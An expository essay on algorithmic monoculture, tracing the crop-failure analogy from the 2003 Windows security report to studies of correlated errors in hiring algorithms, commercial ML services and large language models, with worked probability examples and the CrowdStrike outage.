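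The report became news largely because its lead author, Dan Geer, left his job at @Stake on September 23, 2003, the day before the date on the report. Geer had been chief technology officer of the security firm, which did business with Microsoft. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), @Stake said that it had not sanctioned the report and did not share its views. Many people suspected pressure from Microsoft, but both companies denied it. The report's publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, had interests of its own because its members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle. In its introduction to the report, the association accused Microsoft of making software complex to shut out rivals illegally. Geer replied that nobody had paid for the work and that it was about monoculture, not about whose system was better. Co-author Peter Gutmann told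 the NZ Herald that the problem would be the same if everyone used Linux.

The dismissal brought the idea a far larger audience, but the crop history became less accurate as it was retold. The Lumper was a watery potato, and the Irish later came to rely on another variety, the Champion. The NZ Herald's columnist called the Lumper "deliciously tasty" and wrote that the Irish made sure to plant several kinds of potato after the famine. Route Fifty pointed out a more serious problem, that the report ignored the benefits of a standard system. An office with two operating systems has to train people on both and might have to test and install twice as many patches.

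In June 2004 Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. This time Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, named specific crops: Irish potatoes, Southern cotton and Brazilian cocoa. Charney objected to "forced diversity". He pointed out that Slammer had infected far less than 1 percent of the machines on the Internet, yet its traffic measurably affected the whole network (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). To prevent that, Charney said, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. This was a good answer to the claim that a little variety would keep the Internet safe, but the attack Geer feared, which would disable most of the machines, would be a greater loss than a slow network.

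Geer also answered the security expert Marcus Ranum, who had argued that Windows was no monoculture because every PC had its own mix of settings, patches and add-ons. Geer replied that a monoculture means common vulnerability has passed a critical threshold, which people may recognize only afterward, and that it "does not imply identicality". The National Research Council made the same point about crops in its definition of genetic vulnerability. As an example, Geer cited recent attacks on equipment that used SNMP, a protocol for managing networks. He attributed the problem to a single compiler that nearly all makers of this equipment had used for part of their code.

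### From computer security to automated decisions

The comparison was first applied to automated decisions in writing about lending. In 2014 the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale likened the credit scoring used before the financial crisis to farming technology "vulnerable to one unanticipated bug". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) quotes them and opens with the same analogy, a crop that a single pathogen can attack, but cites no particular crop failure.

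Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that the dangers of a shared algorithm "run much deeper" than the analogy with crops suggests. The analogy implies that a shared algorithm does better in normal times and much worse after an unexpected shock. They prove that when competing firms all adopt a more accurate algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even without a shock. The equivalent for corn would have been lower yields from T-cytoplasm before race T arrived, but the early trials found no such loss.

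Kleinberg and Raghavan used "monoculture" to describe decision-makers who all use the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues broadened the term to similar systems that share components, writing that some kinds of sharing "can be reinterpreted as monoculture". The shared component might be training data or a foundation model (also called a base model), which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Two products can therefore look and behave differently and still belong to one monoculture. The researchers were concerned about people whom every employer or lender turns down. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made such blanket rejection more common, while sharing foundation models gave mixed results.

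Financial regulators began using the word at about the same time. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in July 2023 that investors might act alike because they were "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator", according to Fortune (2023). In early 2024 he called monocultures a classic source of systemic risk, in remarks quoted by Cooley PubCo (2024).

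### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Many recent writers use "monoculture" as a technical term without mentioning farming. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models and so share flaws, biases and security holes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses "monoculture collapse" for cases where an organization's agents check one another's work but fail on the same inputs because they are all built on the same model. This applies the 2003 argument about spare machines to reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) brings the argument back to software security. If one model writes, defends and tests a program, a flaw that the model tends to overlook can get past all three stages.

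In European law, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses "monoculture effect" only for the failure of a single model used across critical infrastructure, and treats simultaneous failures of several models as a separate risk. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, use the term "model uniformity" instead. Their note for SUERF lists it among five features of AI that could affect financial stability.

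*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, a 2026 paper, calculates how much capital a firm would need per AI agent to cover recoverable losses at a 99 percent confidence level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they all share a base model. Sharing a model therefore requires about five times as much capital, though still less per agent than a single agent needs alone. The result depends on the assumed correlation between the agents' failures.

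A few writers have returned to biological comparisons. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) opens with the Irish famine and the banking crisis of 2007–08. *Culture in the Code* (2026) uses the single-species forests of German scientific forestry, where the soil degraded and the trees became more vulnerable to disease and storms. That example suits a different worry, that AI systems will slowly crowd out other kinds of knowledge.

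### Why the comparison took hold

The comparison is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to have acted foolishly. Each seed company saved money on detasseling, and each firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model gets a better algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about shared datasets and models, which spread the cost of development over many users. Windows fits less well because Geer and colleagues blamed Microsoft for locking its customers in, whereas no supplier forced T-cytoplasm on the seed companies.

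The people at risk also can't easily see what they share. A farmer in 1970 could compare the height and yield of two hybrids but not their cytoplasm. A job applicant rejected by ten companies has no simple way to learn that all ten bought the same screening software. Bommasani and colleagues note that 700 companies, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor, HireVue. In a conference poster on the same work, they list this lack of awareness as an obstacle to diagnosing the problem.

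Crop failures also show why a good record is weak evidence of safety. American farmers grew T-cytoplasm corn for more than a decade before race T became a problem, and exporters relied on the Gros Michel for about seventy years. Geer told his audience that all monocultures "live on borrowed time". That warning is hard to test, because a vulnerable system can go years without a disaster, just as a safe one can. In 2003 Geer and colleagues could at least point to worms that had already spread through Windows machines.

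Finally, crop epidemics are a vivid example of how one cause can harm everything that shares a weakness. Race T spores spread from Florida to Ontario in about six months and could kill T-cytoplasm plants sold under any brand name. A computer worm spreads in a similar way among machines with the same flaw, but much faster.

### Why corn fits better than the potato

In arguments about farming, the corn blight is the usual example. Butterflies and Wheels' *The Anti-Monoculture Mania*, which defends monoculture, complains that critics of monoculture cite the Irish famine when they are not citing the corn blight. Writers on computing have mostly chosen potatoes or cotton, perhaps because more people know of the famine. But corn is the closer match for AI products built on a shared model.

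| | Irish potatoes, 1845 | American corn, 1970 | AI products on one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the units share | All their genes, within a variety | One cytoplasm | The base model |
| What differs | Nothing inherited, within a variety | Nuclear genes | Further training, instructions and surrounding software |
| What the buyer sees | A familiar variety | Many hybrids and brands | Many products and brands |
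| Would another common choice have helped? | Hardly, since the other varieties were susceptible too | Rarely, since most hybrids had T-cytoplasm | Only if it used a different base model |

Lumper potatoes are clones, so a field of them resembles a building full of identical computers. That comparison is reasonable for Windows in 2003. A company that buys AI products from two vendors is more like a farmer who plants hybrids from two seed firms. Both think they have spread their risk, but they have not if the weakness is in a part that the two products share.

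Ordinary measures of diversity can miss that part. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2013), in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, cite the Lumper and recommend the Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* uses a version that gives the effective number of different models. If type $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, that number is

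$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

For a hundred corn hybrids with equal shares, $D$ is 100. If we count cytoplasms instead, and 85 percent of the same plants have T-cytoplasm while the rest have normal cytoplasm, $D$ is about 1.5. The result therefore depends on which component we count. Even a count of base models could overstate diversity, because models from different companies may share training data.

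The comparison with corn is imperfect because a company that trains a base model further can alter the model itself, whereas breeders who crossed T-cytoplasm into a new line left the cytoplasm, and its sensitivity to the toxin, unchanged. Bommasani and colleagues found that how a model was adapted affected how often the resulting systems failed the same people, so products built on one model may only partly share a weakness.

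Partial sharing still matters for a company that uses one product to back up another. If each product gives a wrong answer 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1 question in 400. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 1 in 60.

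## What shared AI systems get wrong together

A company that runs five AI systems and follows the majority expects them to correct one another's mistakes. Suppose each system gives the wrong answer to 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are wrong with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086,$$

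or about 0.9 percent. If the five always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the company might as well use one system. Partial sharing falls in between. If a single draw settles the result for all five systems on 30 percent of questions, as it did for the 100 fields in the earlier example, the majority errs on about 3.6 percent.

Shared errors can come from algorithmic monoculture, and they can lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the bad result from every decision-maker they face. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) describes three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten strong candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least two offers.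 Each company's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, so an auditor who checked the companies one at a time could not tell the cases apart.

In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure that does show it. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decision-makers erred independently:

$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the same person})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k},$$

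where $f_i$ is the error rate of decision-maker $i$. In the example, the expected share is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent. When all three companies reject the same two candidates, the actual share is 20 percent and $H$ is 25. When they reject different candidates, $H$ is 0.

Homogenization can happen without an algorithm, since hiring managers with the same prejudices will turn away the same people. It also isn't always unfair. For example, every law firm can fairly reject a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

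### Same model, shared parts, or separate models that are alike

The simplest kind of monoculture is two decision-makers using one model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor pymetrics used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies through the same model got the same score from both, so the second application offered no chance of a better score.

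More often, the models differ but share a component, such as training data or a base model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), calls this the "weaker but more typical form" of monoculture. Most pymetrics models took this form. Each employer had its own model, but all the models scored applicants on how they played online games, and 12 of the games were the same for every position.

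Models built by separate companies can also resemble one another, because their developers train on much of the same public internet text and adjust the models toward similar ideas of a helpful answer. In that case, a buyer may have no shared component to look for. Switching to another model avoids the problem of a shared model, and avoids that of a shared component if the new model has different components, but it may do little about models that have independently become alike.

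### Why two firms can do worse with a better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock. They modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a more accurate algorithm. The two sets of recruiters are equally accurate and judge independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

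Suppose the pool has one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones. A firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate last 40 percent of the time and first the rest of the time. The algorithm makes this mistake only 20 percent of the time.

If both firms rely on recruiters, the outstanding candidate goes unhired only when both sets of recruiters make the mistake, which happens 16 percent of the time ($0.4 \times 0.4$). If both firms buy the algorithm's list, this rises to 20 percent, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, because both firms use the same list and make the same mistake.

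They may buy it anyway. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm with the algorithm hires the candidate 80 percent of the time when it goes first. When it goes second, the rival must first overlook the candidate, so the firm's chance is $0.4 \times 0.8$, or 32 percent. The average of the two is the 56 percent. The firm is better off with the algorithm whether or not the rival has it too, but when both have it, each firm's chance drops from 42 to 40 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

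The loss occurs only when the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters. If it missed the outstanding candidate less than 16 percent of the time, the firms would do better sharing it than relying on recruiters. If it missed that candidate between 25 and 40 percent of the time, a firm whose rival already had the algorithm would do better keeping its recruiters, so the two firms would use different methods.

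Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings have different top candidates, the top candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

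The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather have its own independent ranking. If the algorithm improves until that firm no longer prefers either method, sharing the algorithm is worth the same to the firm as using recruiters while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, using recruiters is worth less to the firm in that case than when its rival uses them too. A very slight further improvement makes both firms adopt the algorithm, even though their combined result is still worse than when both used recruiters.

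This shows that a loss is possible, but it may be small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4 percent lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard description of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. Under another model, with 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using its rival's list than by making an equally accurate one of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which a combined gain became a combined loss, but they had to include candidates whose wages exceed what they produce.

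*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on how much total welfare a related kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to welfare in that market. The theory is therefore a good reason not to judge a shared algorithm by its accuracy for a single user, but it is weak evidence that employers are losing much.

### Experiments with shared data and base models

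Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data causes shared errors by training small groups of models. Each model in a group predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The researchers compared groups whose models all learned from the same randomly chosen records with groups whose models each learned from different records drawn from the same source. The sources included 1,000 German loan contracts and US census data, and the researchers averaged each result over 25 runs.

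Models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people than models trained on separate records, although average error rates were nearly identical. Like the Wisconsin trial of corn inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, this comparison changes one factor and keeps the rest the same, so it is good evidence of cause. In some settings, however, failures overlapped as much or more among the models trained on separate records, and the gap closed as the datasets grew.

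Bommasani and colleagues built models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, a base model trained on a much larger collection of images and text, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. Surprisingly, the models trained without CLIP had more failures in common. The researchers suspect that these models had picked up quirks of the celebrity collection, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid. A shared component can thus reduce shared errors if the models would otherwise share something narrower, such as a smaller set of training data.

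The results for text models were closer to what the researchers had expected. Models made by training only a final layer on top of an unchanged base model had the most failures in common. But models that kept 99.92 percent of the base model's internal numbers had about as many failures in common as models in which all of those numbers could change. How much of a base model two products keep is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

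Commercial services from separate companies also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues used records of how nine services performed on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. Three services classified the sentiment of text, three recognized spoken commands and three judged emotions from faces. On one set of spoken digits, the services from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7 percent of the recordings. They were all wrong on 12.9 percent, nearly five times as many.

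Making one service more accurate did little for the cases that every service got wrong. When Amazon's sentiment service improved on one dataset, it corrected 303 of its earlier errors, but none were cases that both other services had also got wrong. Across all the improvements studied, cases that all the other services failed made up about 10 percent of the corrections, although they were 27 percent of the errors available to correct.

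People make shared mistakes too. When Toups and colleagues compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists, the dermatologists' results were more alike than the models'. However, the models' results were more alike on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin, and the dermatologists' results showed no such difference.

### The same wrong answers from different chatbots

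The largest of these measurements covers more than 350 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues took the questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
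|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face, where this information was available. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 percent. Buyers who pick the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they would expect from two different brands.

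In one unusual case on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Shared errors also affect companies that use one model to grade another. If the grader would have made the same mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. In the study, graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models made by the same company as the grader.

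Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With a different language model at each firm, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75 percent, because all would interview the same quarter. Using different models avoided most of the exclusion caused by a single model, but far from all of it. Some of the remaining exclusion may have been justified, because some résumés are a poor fit for a job.

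In a fuller simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. This fits the hiring theory, in which accuracy and independence both help, but a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh some loss of independence. The newest models tested were from 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

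### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

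Averaging the three forecasts would therefore reduce the error very little. If the models' errors are equally large, then by the variance formula for correlated failures the average would have about 85 percent of the error variance of one forecast, compared with 33 percent if the errors were independent.

Spiro says the models work as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But the models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models reason differently, because they all forecast the same outcome and some outcomes surprise everyone. If several people each give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and it lands heads, their forecasts are all off by the same amount in the same direction, though none of them made a mistake.

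Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from the two periods. The forecasts had moved slightly toward what the models would later predict. Most of that movement was also toward the true outcome, and once he allowed for this, the remaining shift toward the models' predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

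The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their error score was about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to copy a chatbot. In a separate comparison across five subject areas, human biases resembled the models' biases before ChatGPT but not afterward. Spiro suggests the models had learned human biases from their training data, but five subject areas are too few to be conclusive.

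### How much agreement to expect

All these measurements compare actual agreement with the agreement expected from independent systems. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that the expected agreement depends on the researcher's choices. Their challenge comes from within the field, since Garg worked on the study of correlated language-model errors and Raghavan on the original hiring model.

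Each of the five systems from the beginning of this section errs on 10 percent of questions. Suppose that 80 percent of the questions are easy and every system gets them right, while on the other 20 percent each system has an independent 50 percent chance of error. Any two systems are then both wrong on 5 percent of all questions. A researcher who knows only their accuracy would expect 1 percent and conclude that they share a weakness, even though the hard questions explain all of the extra shared errors.

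Jo and colleagues made this kind of allowance with a method from educational testing, called item response theory. It estimates the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. They applied it to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Without the easiness term, most models appeared strongly correlated. With it, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

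The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated, although they probably have much in common. Correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes, so it attributes mistakes that all the models share to the difficulty of the questions. The researchers found the same pattern with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes.

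They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models share little beyond the difficulty of the questions, or share so much that the method can't detect it.

Toups and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument and deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, because a question that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. For example, they could easily name the emotions in sample photographs that all three commercial services got wrong. If a question is hard for an entire generation of models because of how developers trained them, calling the question "difficult" hides the monoculture.

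Some findings depend on the baseline much less than others. Bommasani and colleagues used the same prediction tasks when they compared shared records with separate ones, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The finding that models from one company agree more also comes from comparing pairs on the same questions. The link with accuracy is more doubtful, because accurate models err mainly on the hardest or most misleading questions, where any system may pick the same wrong option.

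The cause of shared errors may not matter to a user. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority of the five systems is wrong on half of the hard questions, or 10 percent of all questions. A single system has the same error rate, so voting doesn't improve accuracy. The cause does matter to someone trying to fix the problem, because a different model would help with a shared blind spot but not with a question that no system could answer.

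### Limits on avoiding joint errors

If shared data leads to shared errors, each developer could collect its own data. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a particular applicant. Five models trained on separate samples, each as large as the original, would all misjudge that person only 0.03 percent of the time ($0.2^5$). But this takes five times as much data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when a single dataset can achieve a similar reduction in shared errors.

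Whether retraining can prevent several models from all failing the same person depends on why they fail. Training usually involves random choices, such as a model's starting values. If a person's result depends mostly on those choices, developers can retrain on the same data with new ones, and the models are then unlikely to all fail that person. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" procedures, which usually produce the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same. Their errors come mainly from the random choices rather than the sample, so each new run is nearly a fresh attempt, and the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

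Retraining on the same data can't help if the data is at fault. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 percent chance of including nobody with that background, and every model trained on it may reject such people because the data contains no evidence about them. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance to 0.7 percent, and one of 7,000 to 0.09 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, developers need some such increase in data no matter how many models they train.

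In this example, all the models can be highly accurate overall because the group they fail is so small. The proofs cover yes-or-no classification with randomly drawn data, and nobody has shown how closely they describe chatbots trained on much of the internet. For an employer, though, a second model trained on the same data protects against bad luck in training but not against a gap in the data.

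### Outages and shared rejections in practice

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing center in Memphis, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

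SpaceXAI apologized to other companies that use the Memphis center, which made a common cause seem possible. But a day later no public information had confirmed one, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the outages were a coincidence or came from a hidden shared dependency.

These were outages rather than errors of judgment. Pavithran's *ChatGPT down in UAE* describes another outage, the worldwide ChatGPT failure in July 2026, which also affected developers who had built products on OpenAI's models. Users notice an outage at once, and it ends when engineers repair the service. But a shared error of judgment can continue for years, because each wrong answer looks like an ordinary one and the people it harms seldom compare results.

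Hiring records are a real example of shared judgments. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained nearly 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played pymetrics' assessment games once, and the company reused their results whenever they applied to another of its clients in the next 330 days. Its models recommended against 42 percent of applications on average. The researchers counted these as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

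Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any of them. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are stricter than others and people who apply ten times are not typical. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected everywhere was also higher than the study's baseline, which uses the rejection rates of the actual positions.

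They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment almost exactly matched the pattern expected if each company decided independently. But the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to all reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and a weak candidate may be rejected everywhere even when employers judge independently.

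The researchers also reran 495 models on every applicant in a random sample. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models. But people apply to only a few jobs, usually similar ones. When the researchers simulated applications to related positions, an applicant had to apply to 25 to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

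Shared screening affected groups as well as individuals. US guidelines call for scrutiny when an employer selects members of one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But about 11 percent of individual positions met the criteria for scrutiny for Black applicants, and 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

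The researchers could not tell whether the rejections were mistaken, because they had no record of how well the rejected people would have done the work. But applying to several employers gave people fewer separate chances than they would have had if the employers had decided independently.

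## Where the comparison with crops breaks down

In 2004 the software developer Mike Gunderloy dismissed warnings about computer monocultures as "rubbish" because "computers are not potatoes". In his ADTmag article, *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, he complained that such analogies let people avoid thinking about the actual subject. CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, an account of Geer's debate with Charney that year, acknowledged that the biological metaphor had some power but said Geer should have talked more about computers. Some differences between crops and AI systems make a shared model safer than a uniform crop, and others make it more dangerous.

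### Mutation and deliberate attack

A fungus has to evolve to attack a crop and then spread from plant to plant, whereas an error in an AI model is in every copy from the day of release. This should make accidental errors easier to prevent, because testers can look for them before anyone relies on the model. Jones and Mangelsdorf could not have tested their corn against race T in 1951, since nobody knew of it. But testers find only the kinds of error they look for, and users of a faulty model don't get the months of warning that northern growers had as race T moved up from Florida.

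Human attackers are more like a pathogen, because they keep finding new weaknesses. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that they may be worse, because disease strikes at random while attackers prefer common systems, where the results are more spectacular. But natural selection also favors pathogens that can infect the most common hosts, as race T did. Attackers can work much faster, though. They can try thousands of inputs on a popular model, and an input that works against one product may well work against others that use the same model.

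Gunderloy doubted that popularity was what attracted attackers. The Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's IIS, yet the worms attacked IIS. He blamed Microsoft's poor code and the number of people who disliked the company. The Code Red worm supports his view, since Microsoft had only 23 or 24 percent of Internet servers when it struck, according to *Diversity as defense*, a message to a mailing list for network operators. Geer, writing in ACM Queue, cited simulations in which the risk of a general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike. Code Red did serious damage well below that level, so a competitive market may not be varied enough to prevent such attacks.

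Variety also protects less against deliberate attacks than against accidents. In a mailing-list message, the security researcher Crispin Cowan (2003) pointed out that different systems help against random, independent faults, but that an intelligent attacker can defeat two systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. Cowan added that the defender's effort also roughly doubles. Breeders can gain more by adding a second resistance gene to the same plant. If one spore in a million can overcome each gene, and the two abilities arise independently, only one in a trillion can overcome both.

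Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report on Windows, later described three flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He notes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks, patches and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims, or about 1 percent. Such differences offer less protection to AI products that send their questions to one shared model, because a firewall that can stop a worm can't correct a wrong answer.

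### Fast repairs and fast mistakes

Seed companies could not supply every farmer with resistant corn until the spring of 1972. Gunderloy thought software was much easier to repair. After a potato blight, he wrote, "your only hope is to eat turnips", whereas Microsoft's programmers could work around the clock on a patch for the Slammer worm. Slammer was a poor example, because the patch already existed and many owners had not installed it. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can avoid this problem by replacing the model for all its customers at once.

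A software provider can also send all its users a bad update at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

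Windows crashed because the file supplied 21 pieces of data where the program expected 20, which made the program try to read memory it should not have. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the file through. The company trusted the checker partly because four earlier releases of the same kind, in March and April, had caused no trouble.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Someone had to repair each one by hand unless administrators could automate the work (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that by the evening of July 29 about 99 percent of its Windows installations were online again, close to the normal level. Repairing the computers, even largely by hand, was therefore far quicker than growing new seed.

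Companies can limit this kind of damage by releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of Falcon, including the AI models inside it. Its own staff received them first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file by a faster route, meant for responding to new kinds of attack, and has since added stages to that route too. If 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers had received the file first, and engineers had withdrawn it just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed.

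A staged release works because most users still have the old version when the first users of the new one discover a fault. It gives little protection against a weakness that takes years to appear. T-cytoplasm corn would have passed a staged release, since farmers had good harvests from it for more than a decade.

Some AI faults will also be harder to repair than CrowdStrike's. The company could prevent its fault from recurring by checking the number of fields. To fill a gap in a model's training data, for example, developers have to discover the gap and then get new data.

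### Errors that look like agreement

An error of judgment shared by AI systems is much harder to notice than a crop failure or a software crash. In August 1970 farmers could see the corn dying in their fields, and CrowdStrike's failure left blue screens in airports and train stations. But someone who asks two AI systems the same question and gets the same answer will usually be more confident in it, even if it is wrong.

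If two AI systems each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, the value of a second opinion depends on how often they get the same questions wrong.

| Correlation between errors | How often the systems agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

Shared AI is more dangerous than a uniform crop in that the user sees more agreement as the correlation rises, even though that agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer.

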